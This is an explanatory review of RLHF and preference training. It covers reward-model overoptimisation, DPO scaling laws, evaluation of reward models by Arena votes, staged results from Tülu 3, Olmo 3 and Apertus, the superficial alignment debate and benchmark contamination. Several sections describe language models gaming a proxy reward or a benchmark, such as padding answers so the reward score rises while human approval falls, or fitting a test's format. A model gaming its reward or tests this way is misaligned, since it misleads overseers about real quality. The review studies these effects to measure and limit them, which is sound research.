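The first is ordinary error. A reward model's score combines what people really like with mistakes, so choosing the answers with the highest scores also selects for mistakes in their favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. Let $X$ be an answer's true appeal and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. If the reward model gives the score $\hat{x} = X + Z$, the expected true appeal is

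$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of error can slow the rise in approval but can't reverse it.

A reversal requires the reward model's errors to get worse as training continues. Suppose the longer answer in a comparison was usually better because it was more complete. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The language model then writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, and their scores keep rising while approval falls because people find them padded.

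Dubois and colleagues found that, with human feedback, training harder with PPO or letting the reward model choose from more answers kept raising the reward-model score, while the human win rate rose at first and then fell. Noisy simulated feedback produced the same pattern, but feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. They suspect this happens partly because inconsistent labels make the reward model worse.

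In the GPT-4 experiment, however, GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the steady rise shows only that GPT-4's ratings kept rising. GPT-4 also rated the best of 1,024 answers far above PPO, but human evaluators did not. Yet it agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human annotator. An LLM judge can therefore match human agreement on ordinary pairs of answers and still fail to detect over-optimisation.

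An OpenAI experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), had already shown this pattern. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked people to compare each model's summaries with those the posters had written themselves. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even as the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

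With moderate training, the benefit was large. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and SFT. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction with another family of models, also found gains that grew with model size.

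Stiennon and colleagues also tried optimising ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they optimised the reward model. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, on summaries from a feedback-trained model. This suggests that an automatic measure can become less useful as models improve, even if they aren't trained on it.

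### Gao's formula

Tracing such curves precisely takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

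They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score $R$, counted from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The constants differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty in the RLHF objective.

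For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is a gold score of 1.8 at $d \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. At $d \approx 12.2$, a divergence of about 148, the model is back to its starting quality. The proxy's score keeps rising for most of the way there, so the decline isn't visible from the training run itself.

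Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size learnt almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The penalty for drift did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it had only the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

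The gold model is also a cleaner standard than human judgment, because its judgments are always consistent and it belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. The curves show what is lost when a proxy imitates the gold model imperfectly, but not what is lost when the judgments it learns from are wrong, as when people approve of a false answer.

### What later work found

DPO showed the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on the Reddit summaries, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the penalty for drift was weak, win rates often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass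 over the data. The problem was worst in the smallest model, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for Gao's exact formula.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

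$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. But picking the best requires knowing which one it is, and the comparisons cover only so many answers. Whichever of the two limits is lower sets the gain.

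The returns on extra data therefore shrink fast. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need $10^{16}$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The square-root-of-log curve explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well (99.0% against 99.2% in the main experiment), so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

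### Which reward models lead to models that people like

Developers can't run a human evaluation for every candidate reward model, so they usually check how often each one picks the better of two answers in a test set and assume that higher accuracy will produce a better chat model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption with human votes and turned the results into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

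The experiment used one starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and nine well-known reward models. The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers, and its highest-scoring answer to each prompt was paired, as the preferred answer, with one of the others. Training the starting model with DPO on each reward model's pairs produced nine chat models that differed only in the reward model used. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these nine models, the starting model and two other Llama models.

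| Model | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for comparison | 1228 | 1218–1238 |
| DPO with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| DPO with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| DPO with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| DPO with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| DPO with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model** | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
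| DPO with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| DPO with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| DPO with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| DPO with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine reward models led to a clear gain. Another four led to none, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. The best result was 38 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. This gain closed three quarters of the gap between the starting model and a model almost nine times as large.

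The starting model was a chat model that Meta had already tuned on preferences. The experiment therefore measures what a second round of preference training adds, and a first round on an SFT model could well add more. The test was also similar to the training data, as 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, where the voting took place.

The best predictor of the votes was also the simplest, a reward model's accuracy at predicting individual human choices in a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes. Accuracy in the model's weakest categories of prompt predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones also predicted the votes, especially in mathematics, but less well. Frick and colleagues attribute this to people not always preferring the correct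 answer.

Some plausible measures of a reward model failed to predict the result of training. A reward model can rank whole chat models by averaging its verdicts on their answers, but how well that ranking matched the human one had almost no relation to the training result. This makes sense because DPO learns from choices between answers by a single model. A reward model may be able to tell a strong chat model from a weak one without being able to make those finer choices.

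RewardBench, the standard test of reward models at the time, also failed to predict Arena scores. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have *lower* Arena scores after training. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and small differences between high scores may mean little, so the result doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

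*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, supports this reading. Among weak reward models, the score on the new test roughly predicted how well PPO would work. Reward models with moderate or higher scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, all led to similarly good results, as measured by benchmarks rather than human votes. It mattered more whether the reward model had been built from the same starting point as the language model. If it had not, even a top-scoring reward model often brought no improvement.

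The positive findings also need some caution. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the votes, but with nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also found this correlation by searching many combinations of measures and prompt types, which tends to inflate the best result.

### How a model can win more often and still rank answers badly

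Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of answer pairs as people do. They also found that DPO training changes the rankings little. By the time a model with 2.8 billion parameters began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model ranked wrongly at the start.

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, compared with the starting model, even if the rejected answer is still more likely.

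Such a shift can raise the win rate even if the ranking stays wrong. In the earlier example, the worse answer starts out 100 times likelier, 60% of raters prefer the better one, and perfect training multiplies the better answer's odds by about 58. Assume the model only ever writes one of these two answers. It gives the better answer 1% of the time before training and 37% afterwards. The worse answer is still likelier, but the trained model wins about 54% of comparisons with the starting model.

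Low ranking accuracy is therefore compatible with the human win rates in AlpacaFarm and on Chatbot Arena. Rafailov and colleagues examined a related measure, the share of pairs on which DPO had shifted the odds in the right direction. Among models of the same size, this share had no visible relation to the win rate.

Training for better ranking accuracy can even lower the win rate, since the two measures diverge late in training. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the loss on held-out pairs was still improving when the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, began to fall, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

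### Whether the gains carry over to new domains

All the win rates so far were measured on prompts similar to those used in training. If feedback teaches a model something general about good answers, the gain should also appear on other kinds of prompts.

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues had models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles without further training. Labellers rated the feedback-trained models well above SFT models trained on the same Reddit data, and almost as high as a model trained on news summaries. At equal length, the largest feedback-trained model did better than the human-written reference summaries. But the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, so the references are a low standard.

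*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods. One method, GRPO, is reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to the reference summaries.

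| Training, on Reddit data only | Reddit posts (%) | News articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues stress that the gap between Reddit and news is 32 points for DPO and only 4 for GRPO, and conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. The news results support a milder reading. All three methods score nearly the same on news, more than 20 points above SFT, and the base model already had a gap of 29 points. DPO did no worse than the others on news and far better on Reddit. Its gain over SFT was 30 points on Reddit and about 22 on news.

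The second model, OLMo 3 7B, gave similar results when SFT covered both domains. DPO on Reddit preferences then raised the win rate from 41.5% to 87.8% on Reddit and from 40.4% to 66.9% on news, so the gain on news was a little over half the gain on Reddit.

Question answering gave a less encouraging result. After SFT and DPO on answers to engineering questions, Llama's win rate on cooking questions was about 61%, the same as the base model's. Some answers also treated cooking as an engineering problem, which the judge did not at first penalise. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the win rate fell by about 4 points.

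The judge was checked against people only on question answering, with 60 items per domain. It agreed with the human annotators 62 to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77%. The summarisation figures were not checked this way, although the human ratings from 2020 agree with them in direction.

In a further experiment, a larger model wrote summaries of news articles, and Llama learnt to prefer these to the reference summaries. Its win rate on news rose to 78.5%, but SFT on the larger model's summaries, without preference training, reached 83.4%. The summaries also became monotonous. About 10% of those from models trained in this way followed one template, which began with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends, whatever the topic. Only about 0.2% of the human-written summaries did so. Each summary reads well on its own, and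 a judge that sees one article at a time cannot detect the repetition.

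## Open training pipelines: what the base model and the instruction data contribute

AlpacaFarm and the Arena experiment with nine reward models kept the starting model and its instruction data fixed. They measured the gain from feedback training but did not compare it with the gain from a stronger base model or better instruction data. That comparison requires the intermediate models, which companies rarely release. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released all of them, along with the training data, for Tülu 3, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. Newer models have long overtaken Tülu 3, but its developers tested their decisions one by one and published the results.

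### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The developers applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for DPO instead of people. For each prompt, it rated answers from four models on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. DPO then trained the model to favour the top-rated answer over a lower-rated one. Some answers came from Tülu's own SFT model and others from outside models.

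Each cell of the table gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR.

| Type | Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| Knowledge | PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
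| Mathematics | GSM8K (school problems) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Mathematics | MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 19 to 23 points at every model size, a larger and more consistent change than on any other benchmark. MATH scores rose by 9 to 11 points in the two smaller models and fell by 3.5 in the largest, while code scores changed by less than 3 points. RLVR did little for chat. Its clearest effect was a 7.4-point gain on MATH in the largest model, which the developers trained at that stage using only MATH's own training problems.

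The average over all 12 development evaluations rose by 4.1 points after DPO at 8B and by 3.6 at 70B. AlpacaEval accounts for about 43% of the gain at 8B and 54% at 70B. Without it, the averages rise by 2.6 and 1.8 points. Three SFT runs at 70B that differed only in their random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. If DPO runs vary as much, chance could explain the 1.8-point gain at 70B.

Lambert and colleagues compared 8B Llama models trained with SFT only on either the instruction data from the previous version, Tülu 2, or the new data. The new data raised the average from 48.3 to 60.1 and the MATH score from 14.0 to 31.5, but AlpacaEval only from 8.9 to 12.4. So better instruction data accounts for more of the gain on static benchmarks, while preference training accounts for more of the gain with the LLM judge.

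DPO's gain on AlpacaEval doesn't depend on an OpenAI labeller, although OpenAI models both labelled the training data and judged the test. To choose a labeller, the developers had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. AlpacaEval scores ranged only from 18.6 to 21.5, and the highest came from labels by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. LLM judges from different companies may still rate responses similarly to one another but differently from people, and no human evaluators compared the stages.

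### Benchmarks that the developers did not look at

A developer can fit a benchmark without training on its questions. A team that tries dozens of data mixtures and keeps the one with the best scores is partly selecting for fit to those particular tests. Lambert and colleagues therefore divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their choices, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not examine until the models were finished. Each skill had at least one benchmark in each set, except safety, which had no unseen test. They also removed training data that overlapped with the tests.

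The unseen scores are much lower, but the unseen tests may just be harder. IFEval, for example, has 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Its unseen counterpart, IFEval-OOD, has 52 new types, including one that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8B model scores 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. How much a stage of training improves each score is more informative than the gap between them, so the next table compares the improvements from DPO.

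| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard, AGIEval) | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Code (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
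| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.3 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen evaluations. At 70B, though, about two thirds of the gain on those evaluations comes from BigCodeBench, and the developers used only 148 of its problems.

Mathematics is the clearest case of fit to a benchmark. DPO's gain of about 10 points on MATH almost disappeared on the unseen test. Lambert and colleagues suspect the cause is formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models used it even where the unseen test didn't require it. That interfered with their reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss answers. The models may therefore have improved at mathematics by more than the unseen test shows. Either way, the MATH score overstates the improvement a user would notice when asking for answers in another format.

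Instruction data can improve a model's general ability or only its benchmark score. When Lambert and colleagues left the mathematics data out of SFT, the 8B model lost 8 points on MATH and 9 on the unseen mathematics test, so the model had learned something general from that data. Leaving out the synthetic "persona" data, which included practice on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but barely changed the score on new types of instruction (17.6 with the data, 18.0 without). SFT alone had therefore raised the score on a well-known benchmark by 19 points, with no sign that the model followed unfamiliar instructions any better.

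The chat gain is harder to check. On AlpacaEval, the final 8B model scored 34.5, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.2. On HREF, an unseen chat test with prompts written by professionals, the final model scored 32.7 and Meta's scored 38.5. HREF's scoring method agreed with the majority of human annotators 69% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But HREF uses a Llama model as the judge for most tasks and compares every answer with one from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, so it may favour Meta's style just as AlpacaEval may favour OpenAI's.

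### Olmo 3 and the releases of 2026

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, also released a model after every stage, but started from their own base model. They followed Tülu 3's order of stages and reported gains at each one for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The training stages have become harder to tell apart. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning late in the base model's training, where earlier developers would have kept them for SFT. Their reinforcement learning stage covers general chat as well as mathematics and code. A chat gain at that stage therefore needn't come from automatic checks of correctness, and part of a base model's strength may come from instruction data.

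*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest comparable release, two models from a Swiss public project. The team ran SFT first, then RLVR, and preference training last, whereas Tülu 3 used DPO before RLVR. The next table compares the two releases' gains.

| Model | Preference training, gain on AlpacaEval | RLVR, gain on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 23.3 | 0.6 |
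| Tülu 3 405B | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 12.1 | 5.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 33.5 | 7.3 |

Preference training produced a large gain in chat performance whether it came before or after RLVR. RLVR improved the following of precise instructions more in Apertus, where it came straight after SFT, than in Tülu 3, where DPO had already raised the 8B model's IFEval score by 8.3 points. One would expect this if the two methods fix some of the same faults, leaving fewer for whichever comes second, though the two projects also differ in their data and base models.

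The 33.5 points for the larger Apertus model need a caveat because its preference training used a fixed set of comparisons as well as answers the model wrote during training, and the fixed set made its answers longer. Apertus 1.5 also has an optional thinking mode, which raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points with no further training. Someone comparing two chat models can therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in training.

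Checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning are also available for Instella-MoE, a model trained on AMD chips (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

### How much the base model determines

Lambert and colleagues also trained several base models on the Tülu 3 instruction data. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH. Qwen 2.5 7B, a slightly smaller model from Alibaba, scored 49.4 after the same tuning, and a version of Qwen pretrained on extra mathematics scored 56.4. Changing the base model added 18 to 25 points, about twice as much as DPO added to the Llama model.

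OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a single base model before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capabilities.

Multiple-choice questions should show the least difference between the base and RLHF versions, because a base model can pick a letter without being able to hold a conversation. OpenAI noted that it could not compare the two versions fairly on free-response questions. RLHF did make a large difference on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. In Tülu 3, DPO similarly raised the TruthfulQA score by 9 points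 for the 8B model and 12 for the 70B model.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, argue that pretraining limits which tasks a tuned model can solve, just as it does for its base model. They compared base models that had a few worked examples in the prompt with instruction-tuned versions that had none. In both the Llama 2 and Mistral families, tasks that were hard for the base models tended to be hard for the tuned versions too.

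The scores for Llama 2 13B fit the claim on some tasks but not others. On questions about social situations, which the tuning data did not include, the base model scored 37% with no examples, near the chance level of 33%. With examples it reached 64%, and the tuned model reached 61%. Neither model could keep track of seven shuffled objects. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model scored 42% even with examples, while the tuned model reached 74%. The tuning data included MNLI's training set.

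A correlation across tasks between scores before and after tuning also can't show a limit on how much tuning can raise them. If tuning raised every score by 30 points, the order of the tasks would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The experiment used only SFT, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference training.

### Whether tuning teaches only style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for the base model's contribution in *LIMA*, where they argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it only which format and style to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human evaluators judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003,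 which was trained with RLHF, in 65%.

Those figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with text-davinci-003 involves different base models, so it can't show that RLHF is unnecessary. AlpacaFarm avoided that problem, and PPO raised the human win rate there.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The chat model's choice was also the base model's first choice about 78% of the time, and it fell outside the base model's top three only about 8% of the time. Most of these exceptions were matters of style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. They also replaced tuning with a prompting method, URIAL, which gives a base model fixed instructions and three example conversations. With this prompt, strong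 base models received about the same ratings from an LLM judge as their tuned versions.

The small number of changed words is weaker evidence than it looks, because at each step the base model saw everything the chat model had already written, including the opening that set the direction of the answer. Changing a few words can also turn a wrong solution into a right one. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared URIAL with ordinary instruction tuning and found that URIAL scored lower on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models.

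High ratings may not be the right evidence for such claims. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge and code, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. Using a larger base model improved performance, while adding more imitation data barely helped.

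This supports LIMA's claim that a little tuning mostly changes style. But it weakens the evidence from LIMA's human evaluation, because it shows that evaluators can give high ratings to a model that has copied only the style of a better one.

The evidence against the claim comes mainly from mathematics and reasoning. Tülu 3's mathematics data improved scores on a test the developers had never looked at, which a change of style alone is unlikely to do. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples was enough to teach the style of a mathematical answer, but accuracy kept rising with more examples.

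Ettinger and colleagues' comparison table for Olmo 3 shows a larger effect between two models built on the same base, Qwen 2.5 32B. Alibaba's chat version solves 15.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek's version, which had only SFT on examples from the company's much larger reasoning model R1, solves 70.3%. On AlpacaEval, Alibaba's version scores higher, at 81.9 to DeepSeek's 26.2.

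A defender of LIMA could reply that the base model already had the necessary mathematics and that DeepSeek's examples taught it a format, which was to reason at length before answering. That claim is hard to refute if "format" includes lengthy reasoning, but it then no longer implies that tuning matters little, because a user who needs the problems solved would notice the difference between 16% and 70%.

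### A Basque arena: similar gains with voters, different gains on benchmarks

None of these pipelines was evaluated at each step with a large number of human votes. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran such an evaluation for Basque in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, though they did no preference training of their own. They trained 17 new chat models from Llama 3.1 8B, using different combinations of Basque text and instruction data in English, Basque or both, and one more from the 70-billion-parameter version. About 1,680 Basque speakers then cast 12,890 votes in the team's public arena over two weeks. The table shows some of the models, all built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1.

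| Model | Arena score | Average on Basque benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged | 722 | 51.8 |
| trained on instructions in both languages | 936 | 57.5 |
| trained on Basque text | 942 | 62.7 |
| trained on Basque text and English instructions | 1038 | 64.2 |
| the same, with 70 billion parameters | 1141 | 76.5 |

Adding English instructions to the Basque text raised the arena score by 96 points but the benchmark average by only 1.5. Basque instructions raised them by 108 and 1.0. A 100-point lead means winning 56% of comparisons by the formula printed in the study, but 64% on the usual Elo scale, which the formula is supposed to match.

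Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters brought a similar gain in the arena, 103 points, but added 12.3 points on the benchmarks. Voters gave almost equal ratings to the model trained only on instructions and the one trained only on Basque text, although their benchmark averages differ by 5 points. An arena score alone therefore can't show whether a model knows more or answers more usefully.

Sainz and colleagues see the discrepancy as a limitation of static benchmarks. Nearly all of their benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored by which option the model gives the highest probability, so a model can do well without being able to write a usable answer. They explain the arena gain by arguing that training on plain Basque text made the model lose some of the instruction-following ability it had gained from Meta's training, and that the instruction data limited this loss. Part of the gain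 therefore comes from preserving an ability the model already had, and instruction data might have a different effect on a model that had never been trained to chat.

The English instructions and their answers came from Llama 3.1 Instruct itself, so they are unlikely to have taught the model new facts. That fits the view that instruction data mainly affects how a model answers. Meta's earlier post-training also helped, since models that started from its chat version did better than those that started from the base model. The difference was 25 arena points and 3 benchmark points when both were trained on Basque text and on instructions in English and Basque.

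### Why benchmarks and human ratings still agree across models

Across all the models in the Basque arena, average Basque benchmark scores and arena scores had a rank correlation above 0.80. Sainz and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks could stand in for human evaluation. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*. They compared 160 benchmarks with human ratings of more than 11,000 single-turn and 2,000 longer conversations, and found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of rating. A few ratings, including some for safety and dishonesty, were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the benchmarks.

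Schaeffer and colleagues studied only four models, all from the Llama 2 Chat family. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The models differed mainly in size, and all had gone through RLHF. Larger models contain more knowledge and produce better text, so almost any two measures of quality will rise together across such a family.

A correlation between benchmark scores and voter ratings across models is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because it compares one model with another, while the effect of RLHF is a difference between two versions of the same model. In an invented example, three base models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, and voters rate them 1000, 1100 and 1200, so the correlation is perfect. If RLHF then raises every rating by 80 points and lowers every benchmark score by 5, the correlation is still perfect, although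 the two measures moved in opposite directions for every model.

The correlation can also fail for models of similar strength, which are the ones a buyer or developer usually has to choose between. In the Basque study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every benchmark used to test both, averaging 85.5 to 81.5, but voters preferred GPT-4o by 1188 points to 1153.

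## Overlap between training data and benchmarks

Tülu 3's developers judged each stage of training by how much it raised benchmark scores. Those scores are a poor measure of improvement if the training overlapped with the test, which can happen in three ways. The best known is contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's own questions or answers. A model may also have practised the same kind of task, such as picking one of four lettered options, on questions that aren't in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and they don't regard it as cheating. Finally, a developer can choose data mixtures or settings by their benchmark scores. Tülu 3's developers kept some benchmarks unseen because of this risk.

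### Where the overlap enters

Pretraining can fit a model to benchmarks before RLHF begins. Scraped web text may contain benchmark problems and their solutions. Some developers add instruction data to the pretraining text, as with Qwen and Olmo 1.7, or rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing benchmark scores.

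For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues focused on cleaning the data for the last part of base-model training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A preprocessing fault caused the first version of their cleaning tool to miss overlaps with SQuAD v2.

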